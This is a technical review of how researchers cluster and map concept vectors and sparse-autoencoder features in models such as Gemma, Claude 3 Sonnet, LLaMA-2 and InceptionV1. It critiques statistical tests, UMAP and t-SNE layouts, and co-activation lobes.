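Self-agreement measures how much of a grouping stays the same when k-means runs again from a new random start. A low value would be a clear warning, but a high value doesn't necessarily mean the groups are separate, because k-means can cut a continuous cloud in the same place every time if the cloud is longer in one direction than in the others. The score also doesn't measure whether the groups would change with different stories, a different word list or a different number of families, since these are the same in every run.

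The two scores are weak evidence of whether separate groups exist. If 171 emotions were spaced evenly around a ring, there would be no gaps and therefore no clusters. K-means with ten groups would still cut the ring into ten arcs of about 17 emotions, at places that depend on the random start. Cohesion would be about 0.82, because only emotions near a cut would have neighbours in another arc. Two runs with unrelated cuts would have an average ARI of about 0.61.

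Gemma's values, 0.71 to 0.76 and 0.66 to 0.72, are fairly close to these. The numbers for the ring do not apply exactly, because the emotion vectors spread over more directions. Hollowell estimates that their variance is equivalent to an even spread over seven or eight. A proper comparison needs artificial data with the same spread as the real vectors but no clusters. Without it, the two scores fit both ten real families and a continuous space of emotions that k-means has divided up.

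The comparison between models has a similar limit. Across nine pairs of models, the ARI between their families ranges from 0.53 to 0.81, about the same as between different seeds of one model. The underlying similarity tables agree much more closely, at above 0.99, so they are the more reliable result, and the families are one rough summary of them.

### Claude wrote the evidence

Each of these vectors comes from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given the emotion word. Claude has learned from human text that "afraid" and "scared" mean almost the same thing, so its stories about an afraid tenant and a scared tenant facing eviction will include much the same trembling hands and sleepless nights. Any network that processes the two sets of stories will then have similar average activations for them, whether or not it has its own way of organising emotions.

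The ban on naming the emotion does not prevent this and may even add to it. Near-synonyms have largely the same forbidden words, so their stories leave out much of the same vocabulary in addition to sharing other words. When Hollowell checked 300 of the new stories by hand, none used its own emotion word, and 298 clearly conveyed the right emotion. Since the stories do this without naming the emotion, they must convey it through their other words.

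In a control for the six-model study, Hollowell split the 100 topics into two halves and described each emotion only by the words in its stories. An emotion's word profile in one half was closest to the same emotion's profile in the other half about 88% of the time, compared with 0.6% expected by chance among 171 emotions. Removing the single-word emotion names from the texts made no difference. This control doesn't test how emotions group, but it leaves little doubt that the vocabulary of the stories identifies the emotions even when the plots differ.

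In the Gemma studies, Claude wrote the stories but another company's model processed them, which removes one circularity. Claude still wrote the stories for both models, so their agreement has a common cause. In the later study, Hollowell describes the geometry as "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus", which fits the evidence from the embeddings and the word profiles.

One result seems to point the other way. Hollowell measured how the emotion vectors activate together, token by token, in 723 documents from outside the story collection. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, the correlations between their activations match the cosines between their vectors at $r=0.907$. Hollowell takes this as a check that the geometry is not just an artefact of Claude's stories.

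It is a weaker check than it looks. The activation of an emotion vector on a token is essentially the activation's projection onto that vector. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over those tokens, the correlation between the projections onto $v_j$ and $v_k$ is

$$r_{jk}=\frac{v_j^{\top}\Sigma\,v_k}{\sqrt{(v_j^{\top}\Sigma\,v_j)(v_k^{\top}\Sigma\,v_k)}}$$

If the activations vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and this expression equals the cosine between the two vectors, whatever the documents are about. Projections onto two vectors with a cosine of 0.98 would then rise and fall together even on cookery recipes. The high match therefore shows that the variation in the activations is not uneven enough to hide the vectors' geometry. Texts by human writers might still have produced different groups.

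The direct test would be to use stories by a different writer, which Hollowell lists among the experiments still to do. Other studies give mixed evidence. Hollowell reports that van der Ben and colleagues found arousal correlations of 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another, while Maheswaran and Desarkar found that emotion vectors from different datasets could replace each other with little loss.

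Replacing Claude with a second language model would help only partly, because that model would know the same synonyms. A stricter design would ask people to describe an event without showing them any emotion words, then have other people label the emotions. If these texts produced similar groups, the writers' knowledge of which emotion words belong together could not explain the result, although the labellers' knowledge still could.

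## Maps of whole feature dictionaries

The 171 emotion vectors form 14,535 pairs, which fit in a table, but a dictionary of 16,384 features forms about 134 million. For collections that large, researchers draw flat maps in which each dot represents one concept vector and similar vectors should lie close together.

An algorithm can group the original vectors, in which case the map only displays the result, or a person or an algorithm can pick groups out of the map itself. Groups picked from the map can mislead because the usual layout methods produce clumps that are not in the original vectors.

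### A browser for image concepts

In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) mapped concepts learned by the image classifier GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. They built the map for people with no expertise in deep learning. They took 50 images from each class, cut them into pieces at three levels of detail, and recorded the network's activations on every piece. They then used k-means to sort each class's pieces into ten groups. Each group counts as one concept, such as a patch of black and white stripes. This produced 1,211 concepts from 143 classes.

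A second round of clustering, by k-means or an agglomerative method, groups the concepts across classes. It puts zebra stripes with lionfish stripes, and police van windows with beach wagon windows. By default, the number of clusters is the one with the best silhouette score, which is sensible for browsing but doesn't prove that the clusters exist.

Huang and colleagues first drew the concepts as a scatter plot. The dots overlapped and the clusters were hard to tell apart, so the team switched to a grid of hexagons, with one concept per cell and dark lines around each cluster. The grid has no empty space that readers could misread as a gap.

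Ten people, nine of them graduate students in computer science, then tried the tool for almost an hour and a half each. Most found it easy to learn, and several used the map to look for concepts similar to the one they were studying. One participant did this to find out whether "my thought is correct", but if two unrelated concepts share a cluster, the map will seem to confirm a wrong interpretation. The study measured whether people could use the tool, so it supports the claim that clusters help with navigation but doesn't show whether these clusters are the right ones.

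### Neighbourhoods in Anthropic's dictionaries

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on a one-layer language model and plotted the decoder directions of all three on one map. Features for Arabic script formed one tight cluster, and features for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, formed another.

The smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, and the middle one has three: one responds mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers traced the split between letters and digits to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is never followed by another, and a feature that predicts this is useful.

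Pooling three dictionaries also makes the clusters on the map denser. A concept with a single feature in each dictionary will appear as three dots close together, which readers could mistake for a small family of related concepts.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. They picked individual features and looked at which others were closest by cosine similarity. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. They also saw feature splitting, with one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

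Neighbourhoods of features vary in how clearly they divide into groups. Around a feature for immunology, Templeton and colleagues found distinct clusters, including ones for weakened immune systems and particular diseases, with features for legal and social immunity well apart from the medical ones. Around a feature for inner conflict, they found regions for balancing trade-offs, opposing principles and guilt, but these were not cleanly separated.

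The lists of neighbours are fairly solid evidence because they depend on cosines between the full vectors, not on the picture. They suggest that more closely related concepts tend to have closer decoder directions. But the researchers chose which three neighbourhoods to show, so we can't tell how often a randomly chosen feature has sensible neighbours.

The text also strongly influences which regions of a map fill up. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE tends to have a feature for an animal, city or chemical element only if its name appears often enough in the text, and that the frequency needed is lower for larger dictionaries. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. An empty region of the map is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concepts that would belong there.

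### How UMAP and t-SNE build the picture

Most maps of SAE features use a layout method called UMAP. For each vector $i$, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest neighbours (often 15) and gives each neighbour $j$ a link with the weight

$$w_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each vector, so that the weights of its $k$ links always add up to the same total. It then merges the links from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ into one, places the dots on a plane, and moves them repeatedly. Linked dots attract each other, while randomly drawn pairs repel each other.

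The older method, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities. The probability $p_{ij}$ is high if $i$ and $j$ are close compared with the other vectors around them. A setting called perplexity fixes roughly how many neighbours each vector has. On the plane, t-SNE computes a matching probability $q_{ij}$, proportional to $1/(1+r_{ij}^2)$, where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between the dots. It moves the dots to reduce

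$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Drawing close neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, while drawing unrelated vectors side by side adds almost nothing directly. The second error still raises the sum indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must sum to one and a larger value for one pair leaves less for the others.

Both methods adapt the scale to the surroundings of each vector, so the size of an island mostly reflects its number of dots and is a misleading guide to how similar its members are. If every distance inside a group becomes ten times as large and each member keeps the same nearest neighbours, then $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ also become ten times as large and the weights do not change. A family of near-duplicates with cosines around 0.98 can therefore cover the same area as a loose family with cosines around 0.3.

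The gaps between islands are no more reliable. UMAP ignores every distance beyond the $k$ nearest neighbours. Two groups with no links between them repel each other in the same way whether they are slightly different or completely unrelated. The width of the gap depends on this repulsion and the starting positions. UMAP can also split a continuous band of vectors where few features happen to lie.

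Distances across the map are unreliable for a more basic reason, which applies to any flat picture. Most concept vectors are nearly perpendicular and so about equally far apart, but a plane can hold at most three dots that are all the same distance from each other. Even if 16,384 vectors were exactly equidistant, the two farthest dots on their map would have to be more than 130 times as far apart as the two closest, just to fit all the dots in.

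Short distances are the most trustworthy part of the map, but they can also mislead. A vector in a high-dimensional space can have dozens of equally close neighbours, and there is not enough room around a dot on a plane for all of them. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that UMAP maps of SAE features often have misleading neighbourhoods as well as overlapping dots. Two simple precautions are to check a feature's nearest neighbours in the original space before drawing conclusions from the dots around it, and to repeat the layout with a different random seed to see which groups reappear.

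### What PAIR's map places close together

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely accessible map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The map comes from PAIR, a Google research group that works on how people understand AI. UMAP determines each feature's position, hierarchical clustering determines its colour, and a language model named the clusters.

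Their article does not specify which vectors went into UMAP. They could be the decoder directions or text embeddings of the features' descriptions. The article introduces the map right after the labelling step, which suggests descriptions, but decoder directions are the more common choice. It also does not say whether the clustering ran on the original vectors or on their positions in the map.

How to interpret a UMAP map depends on whether it was built from the features' decoder directions or from their text descriptions. If it was built from decoder directions, a cluster of features all described as being about cooking is a finding, because nothing in the procedure forced neighbours to have similar descriptions. If it was built from the descriptions, the same cluster was guaranteed in advance and shows only that the describing model used similar words for these features. The less reliable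 the descriptions are, the weaker that result is. The cluster names do not reveal which input was used, because a language model can write a fluent label for either kind of group.

The Gemma Scope weights are public, so anyone could settle the matter by listing the nearest neighbours of a few hundred features, by direction and by description, and checking which list matches the nearby dots on the map. Not every map will stay open to such checks. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presented an interactive map of features from a much larger model, but the company had deprecated the demo and the programming interface by February 2026.

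Hussein and colleagues draw one conclusion from their map, that many features concern programming, and suggest that this reflects the training data. UMAP's distortions don't affect a count like this. But the count could reflect the text used to train Gemma or the text used to train the SAE, and the map doesn't show which.

Newer tools try to replace the single picture. Concept Explorer (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) arranges the written explanations of SAE features in neighbourhoods at several levels of detail. This makes a large dictionary easier to browse, but the user sees only part of it at a time, so knowing how the neighbourhoods are formed becomes more important.

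### Two hundred clusters of common words

In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) mapped concept vectors that had names from the start. They took 40,000 common English words and had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each. They then recorded the activations of Meta's LLaMA-2 chat models on these scenarios. Each word's concept vector was the main direction in which its activations differed from those of other words.

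The clustering used 10,000 of the words and the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. Each word had a vector of 5,120 numbers at each of 19 layers, so joining them gave 97,280 numbers per word. A linear compression reduced these to 1,712 while keeping 95% of the total squared length. This distorts the data much less than UMAP does, because it removes only directions in which the vectors vary little and does not rescale the distances around each vector.

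They then applied subspace clustering, which looks for groups of vectors that lie close to a common plane or other low-dimensional flat surface. The algorithm expresses each vector as a combination of a few others and links it to them. Spectral clustering then uses these links to divide the vectors into groups. Luo and colleagues set the number of clusters to 200. Their examples include food and drink, money, technology, royalty and personal names.

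As evidence of good clustering, they sort the words in the table of links by cluster and show that blocks appear along the diagonal. The sorting partly produces these blocks, because ordering words by the output of spectral clustering tends to show blocks even if the data has only weak groups. Their UMAP picture places "college" near "university" and shows a boundary between countries and cities, but the 200 clusters do not depend on it.

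Arbitrary signs can also distort comparisons between the joined vectors. The main direction of a set of differences is equally valid when reversed. Luo and colleagues ignore the sign when they compare two words, but this only corrects for a flip of the whole joined vector. Each layer's direction is calculated separately and could flip on its own. If the flips were random, two words with otherwise identical vectors would have an average similarity of about 0.19 instead of 1. The sensible clusters suggest that this did not happen often, or that the subspace method tolerates it.

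PaCE is also one of the few projects in which researchers removed a whole cluster from a model's activations, in this case to make responses to malicious prompts safer. The method writes an activation as a sum of a few concept vectors and drops the unwanted ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing only the concept "harmful" gave a safety score of 57.6%. Removing a cluster of 27 words, including "murder", "bomb", "cruelty" and "insult", raised it to 62.3%.

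This shows the cluster is useful, but the comparison is between 27 concepts and one. Showing that the grouping itself helps would require comparing the cluster with other sets of 27 unpleasant words drawn from several clusters. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank the concepts by how undesirable they were. Removing the top ten gave 65.1%, so ten concepts chosen by meaning did better than the cluster.

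### Most features belong to no dense group

In October 2024, a small team ran HDBSCAN, the density-based method, on the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They used cosine similarity and applied UMAP only afterwards to draw the clusters.

HDBSCAN first measures how crowded the surroundings of each vector are. The core distance $c_i$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. The algorithm then replaces the distance between two vectors with

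$$D'_{ij}=\max(c_i,\,c_j,\,D_{ij}),$$

which pushes isolated vectors further away from everything else. It links vectors in order of increasing $D'$ and watches groups form and merge. Groups that persist over a wide range of distances become clusters, and all other vectors get the label "noise".

For the GPT-2 maps, the team set both $m$ and the minimum cluster size to 3. They also kept the algorithm from splitting groups at distances below 0.3, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.7 if the distance is one minus the cosine. These settings are permissive, since three similar features are enough to form a cluster.

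Even so, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 small, at most about 35% of features fell into clusters, and only in one layer. The team also tried k-means and agglomerative clustering, with mixed results.

A feature counts as "noise" here if no crowded region surrounds it, but it may still be interpretable. The team had hoped the noise group would collect useless features, such as those that fire only on the marker at the start of a text. Nine in ten features fell into that group, so it could not serve as a filter.

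The clusters the team describes are easy to interpret. One contains 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another contains five features for different uses of the word "side", and a third has features for the days of the week plus one for "yesterday". The team judged the clusters by reading the features' descriptions and the words on which the features fired.

That is weak evidence about the clusters as a whole. The numbering implies that one layer of GPT-2 had about 1,300 clusters or more, and the team discusses three of them. The team did not sample clusters at random or compare them with random groups of features. The descriptions in one cluster of 11 features seemed unconnected at first, and the team found the common theme only by looking at the group. They take this as a sign that clusters can help describe features. It may be, but people can find a theme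 in many lists of 11 items, so the person looking for a theme should not have known which lists were real clusters.

The compass cluster comes from an SAE trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer, where the activation contains only the token's embedding and position. Like most of the emotion groups, the cluster exists before the network has processed any context.

The order of the steps also matters. If the team had run UMAP first and then HDBSCAN on the picture, HDBSCAN would probably have put far more isolated features in clusters, hiding the high share of noise, which is the most informative result of this experiment. In the formula for UMAP's links, a feature's nearest neighbour has $D_{ij}=\rho_i$, so its link always has a weight of 1. A feature whose nearest neighbour is almost perpendicular to it therefore gets as strong a link as a feature with a near-duplicate, and the layout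 pulls both pairs together. As a result, isolated features largely disappear from the picture.

Projecting the vectors before clustering them can be reasonable. When almost all distances are similar, which vectors are nearest may be more informative than how near they are, and UMAP mainly preserves which are nearest. Clusters found this way are groups in a network of nearest neighbours. They can be useful, but they do not show that the original space has dense regions separated by emptier space.

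The team also compared UMAP plots from different layers and saw similar shapes in neighbouring layers, which they describe as a progression of the geometry through the network. The resemblance is hard to interpret because the layouts come from separate runs and the clusters in Gemma cover only about a tenth of the features. Comparing the clusters' members across layers would be a better test.

### Families that differ by a rotation

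Researchers can check clusters of InceptionV1 features against an outside standard that language models lack. Before anyone trained an SAE on the model, they had sorted the neurons in its early layers into families by hand. In many families, the neurons respond to the same pattern at different angles. For example, one neuron responds to a curve that opens upwards, and others respond to rotated versions of that curve.

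*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds this kind of relation into the features. A crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct several sets of activations. Gorton's crosscoder takes the activation at one point of an image and is trained to predict the activations at the matching point in 32 versions of the image (16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip). Each feature's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version.

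Rotating the image shifts these blocks along by one or more places, while a flip rearranges them in a slightly more complicated way. For two decoder vectors $f_i$ and $f_j$, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements $g$ and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\cos\big(f_i,\,g(f_j)\big)$$

Two curve detectors that differ by a quarter turn can have a low plain cosine, because they involve different neurons for any one version of the image. But a quarter turn is four of the 16 rotation steps, so shifting one detector's blocks by four places lines them up with the other's, and $S_{ij}$ is close to 1.

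On Gorton's map, the features form separate clusters that largely match the known families. For comparison, Gorton also mapped an ordinary SAE from the same layer, mixed3b, using plain cosine similarity. On that second map, the curve detectors still have some order, but the boundaries between families blur.

The two distances explain much of this contrast. Plain cosine depends on both orientation and the type of pattern, so a curve detector may be closer to a line detector at the same angle than to another curve detector a quarter turn away. Taking the maximum over rotations and flips removes orientation from the comparison, so only the type of pattern separates the features.

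The researchers who sorted the neurons by hand had also put different orientations into the same family. Some of the agreement between the map and the families therefore comes from both ignoring orientation. However, InceptionV1 did learn the rotated copies themselves, since the measure cannot create them and the network's architecture does not require them.

Gorton also gives evidence about symmetry that doesn't depend on a map, by comparing the 32 blocks within a single feature to see how the feature responds as the image rotates. A line detector's blocks repeat after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down, while a curve detector's blocks repeat only after a full turn.

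The two maps use different dictionaries and different distances, so comparing them cannot show which change sharpens the families. To separate the two effects, one could map the crosscoder's features with plain cosine, or give ordinary SAE features a distance that allows for rotation. Gorton describes a version of the second option that compares how features fire on rotated and flipped images, but reports no results for it.

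The layout adds further doubt. Gorton ran UMAP twice, first down to four dimensions and then from four to two, using cosine similarity in the second step. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two points as seen from the origin, but the origin of a UMAP layout has no meaning. The second step therefore treats two points in the same direction from the origin as identical, even if the first step placed them far apart. The islands may well be real, but Gorton judged them by eye. One could instead cluster the features directly from $S_{ij}$ and report the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the hand-sorted families, for both the crosscoder and the ordinary SAE.

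## Features that fire together in Gemma 2 2B

Clustering the decoder directions in Gemma 2 2B with HDBSCAN left more than nine in ten features outside any group. Another option is to group features by when they fire. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts*, then tested whether features that fire in the same stretches of text also have similar directions. This needed testing because neither kind of similarity implies the other.

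### Joint firings in blocks of text

The team used a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, trained on activations from layer 12. On average, 41 features fire on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, including code, scientific papers and chat logs. They used at most 1,024 tokens of each document and split them into blocks of 256, which gives up to 200,000 blocks. A feature counted as present in a block if it fired there with a strength above 1, and two features co-occurred if both were present in the same block.

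With blocks this long, co-activation mostly shows that two features fire in the same kind of text, not that they fire on the same token. The features for "the" and "whose" described earlier almost never fire on the same token, but most passages that contain "whose" also contain "the".

In long blocks, features also often occur together by accident. With 41 of 16,384 features firing per token, the average feature fires on 0.25% of tokens. If a feature fired at that rate independently on each token, it would appear in 47% of blocks. A feature's real firings bunch together, so the true share is lower, but frequent features will still share many blocks by chance.

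### Five coefficients for the same counts

For any two features, let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks that contain both, $m_{00}$ the number that contain neither, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers that contain only the first or only the second. Three of the five coefficients that Li and colleagues compared are simple matching, Jaccard and phi:

$$\mathrm{SMC}=\frac{m_{11}+m_{00}}{m_{11}+m_{00}+m_{10}+m_{01}},\qquad J=\frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}}$$

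$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The other two coefficients are Dice, which is $2m_{11}/(2m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01})$, and overlap, which divides $m_{11}$ by the number of blocks that contain the rarer feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 blocks and two rare features, each present in 100 of them. By chance they would share one block. The table compares a rare pair that shares 50 blocks with a rare pair that shares one. The last column shows two common features, each present in 5,000 blocks, that share the 2,500 blocks expected by chance.

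| Coefficient | Rare pair, 50 shared blocks | Rare pair, 1 shared block | Common pair, 2,500 shared blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Simple matching gives the two rare pairs almost the same score, because nearly all of it comes from blocks where neither feature is present. Jaccard, Dice and overlap separate the rare pairs, but they give two unrelated common features the same score as two strongly related rare ones. Only phi is zero for both unrelated pairs.

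Phi's weakness is that it stays low when one feature is much more frequent than the other. If one feature appears in 100 blocks, and all 100 are among the 5,000 that contain a second feature, the overlap is 1 but phi is only 0.10. Grouping by phi may therefore separate a general feature from its special cases, which a feature family should keep together. Grouping this way also tends to join features of similar frequency.

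The team grouped the features by applying spectral clustering to each table of coefficients, using the standard settings of a common software library and varying the number of clusters. They call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. The phi coefficient gave the best match between lobes and directions, so they used it for their main results. Picking the best of five coefficients biases the match upwards, though probably not by much.

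### Code and mathematics on one side, English on the other

With two lobes, the features divide into roughly equal halves, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English half splits into a lobe most active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and another most active on scientific papers. All five coefficients produce a lobe for code and mathematics.

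To find out what each lobe specialises in, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 Pile documents through the model. They recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block, then counted how often each lobe ranked first for each source of text. These counts don't show how far ahead the top lobe was, so a lobe with 10.1% of its features firing is counted the same whether the next lobe has 10.0% or 2%.

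The mix of sources in the Pile could explain these groups. Features that respond to brackets, indentation and variable names fire together because the Pile contains whole documents of code. A corpus of English novels could not produce a code lobe, even with the same model and SAE. A useful baseline would be to apply the same procedure to individual words instead of features. If words also split into code and English, as seems likely, the two lobes alone are weak evidence of how Gemma represents text.

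Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom also clustered SAE features by co-occurrence, but they were looking for features that do not fire independently and may need to be interpreted together. A lobe of about 8,000 features is far too broad for that.

### How well the lobes match the directions

The lobes look compact on a t-SNE map of the decoder directions, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the team's two numerical tests are better evidence.

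In the first test, they repeated the spectral clustering using the cosines between decoder directions, then measured the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between these groups and the lobes. They also randomly shuffled the labels of the direction groups many times. The real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the mean for the shuffled labels.

That number mostly reflects how many features there are. For two groupings that each divide $N$ features into equal halves, shuffling gives AMI values with a standard deviation of about

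$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,N\ln 2},$$

or 0.00006 for 16,384 features. So 954 standard deviations correspond to an AMI of about 0.06, out of a maximum of 1. Li and colleagues do not print the value, but the axis of their histogram puts it below 0.08, which fits this estimate. A perfect match would be about 16,000 standard deviations above chance. With only 164 features, the same degree of agreement would be less than ten.

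An AMI of 0.06 is modest. If each grouping splits the features in half, about 64% of the features fall on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance. The team also tried other numbers of clusters, up to about a thousand, and the AMI stayed below 0.3.

In the second test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, then tested it on the rest. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two lobes, so guessing gives 0.5. In the histogram, the score appears to be about 0.8. When the team replaced the decoder directions with random ones, the scores were close to 0.5, and the real score was 74 standard deviations higher.

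This count is also a poor measure of the size of the effect. Classifying the 3,277 test features by coin toss would give a balanced accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.009, so even a perfect score would be only 57 standard deviations above chance. The random-direction scores must therefore vary less than coin-toss scores would. This could happen if a classifier that has learned nothing useful assigns most features to the larger lobe.

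An accuracy of about 0.8 is a stronger result than an AMI of 0.06, but the two are compatible. The classifier learns from the lobe labels and can use every dimension to find a boundary between the lobes, while clustering by cosine doesn't use the labels and mostly draws its boundaries in other places. So a feature's direction carries a good deal of information about its lobe, but clustering the directions produces different groups. The accuracy doesn't show that there is a gap between the lobes, since a linear classifier would also do well if features ranged gradually from code to prose.

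The team also compared features without using clusters, by computing each feature's phi with its nearest neighbours by cosine and with a random feature. Pairs of features with more similar directions had higher phi values, and this pattern was stronger at layer 12 than at layer 0. This difference suggests that processing in the network strengthens the link between firing and direction. However, each layer has its own SAE, and features that respond to the topic or style of a whole passage are probably more common in the middle of the network.

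### What the shuffled labels and random directions rule out

Shuffling the labels keeps the group sizes but removes any relation between firing and direction. This rules out that two independent groupings of these sizes would match as well by chance. The test with random directions rules out that a classifier with thousands of weights could predict the lobes from any set of directions. Both results are convincing, and Li and colleagues are right that the match is not due to chance.

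But both null models assume that firing and direction are completely unrelated, which would be surprising for features learned by one SAE from one set of activations. Rejecting this assumption doesn't show why they are related. The version of *The Geometry of Concepts* published in *Entropy* in March 2025 acknowledges that it does not explain why the structure forms.

The tests do not rule out firing frequency as a cause of the match. Phi tends to group features with similar frequencies, and frequency is also related to direction. In a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, the team found that the rarest third of features lie more along the main directions of variation in the activations. A stricter test would shuffle labels only among features with similar frequencies and check how much of the match remains.

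Random Gaussian directions also lack the uneven spread of real decoder directions. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) instead compares against random features from the same dictionary, which preserves the dictionary's overall geometry. At layer 9, it reports an average cosine of 0.065 among features that respond to informal language across several languages, compared with 0.0007 among the random features. Li and colleagues could also preserve the geometry in their classifier test by shuffling the real directions among the features, but accuracy would probably still fall to about 0.5, because shuffling breaks every link between direction and firing, whatever its cause.

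### Similar directions from word statistics alone

The statistics of the text are another plausible cause. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) argued that superposition doesn't account for all the structure in the positions of features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues showed how some of this structure can arise without a language model.

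They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which words, out of 10,000 common ones, occur in each passage of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder compresses each list into a few hundred numbers and reconstructs it. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$. If $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j+b_i\Big).$$

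The sum contains the contributions of all the other words. Most earlier theory assumed that features occur independently. Under that assumption, these contributions act as noise, which favours nearly perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that correlated features sometimes merge into one, but offered no general theory of such cases.

Prieto and colleagues found that the contributions can help when words occur together. "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", so if the two have similar directions, one can help to reconstruct the other. Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. In the idealised case, reconstructing 10,000 words separately requires directions whose squared lengths add up to about 10,000, while projecting the words onto 200 shared dimensions requires a total of only 200.

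With 200 dimensions, UMAP maps of the word directions showed clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models.

When a network compresses text, words that occur together can end up with similar directions. This makes the result in Gemma less surprising but doesn't invalidate it, because the statistics of Gemma's training text may have shaped its representation in the same way.

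Li and colleagues could test the effect of the Pile's mix of sources by repeating the analysis within a single source, such as scientific papers. If lobes formed within that source also matched the directions, the contrast between code and prose could not fully explain the match.

### How the SAE could create the match

The SAE can also bring directions closer together. When the network represents more concepts than the SAE has features, the SAE mixes part of a missing concept into the features correlated with it, which reduces its reconstruction error (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

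They demonstrated this with two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with only one feature. The second concept occurred in a fifth of the cases where the first did, and never without it. The SAE's single direction mainly followed the first concept but also contained a component of the second, about a quarter as large. When two concepts were negatively correlated, the component was negative.

Hedging can make two features more similar if both are correlated with the same missing concept. Suppose two features that fire on code have perpendicular directions in the network, and the SAE has no feature for "this document is code". If each learned direction picks up a component of that concept a quarter as large as its own, their cosine becomes

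$$\frac{(1/4)^2}{1+(1/4)^2}\approx0.06.$$

Cosines between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.02. A shift of 0.06 is small for one pair, but a linear classifier could easily use it if thousands of features share it. Features that tend not to fire on code would pick up a negative component, which would separate the two lobes further.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, in SAEs that they trained on the Pile. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with that of an SAE given the same extra training but no new features. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, but it appeared at every size they tested, up to 65,536.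 Hedging is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the match in Gemma, but nobody has measured how much of the match it explains.

Very uneven variance in the activations could also produce groups. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few extreme values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different combination. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

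Features that jointly reconstruct such a direction could have similar decoder directions and fire together, yet the group would be specific to one training run. This seems less likely to explain the lobes in Gemma, because Li and colleagues found that the variance of the activations is spread more evenly across directions than that of the decoder directions. But they measured this by fitting a power law to the variances along the main directions, and such a fit can miss a single extreme value.

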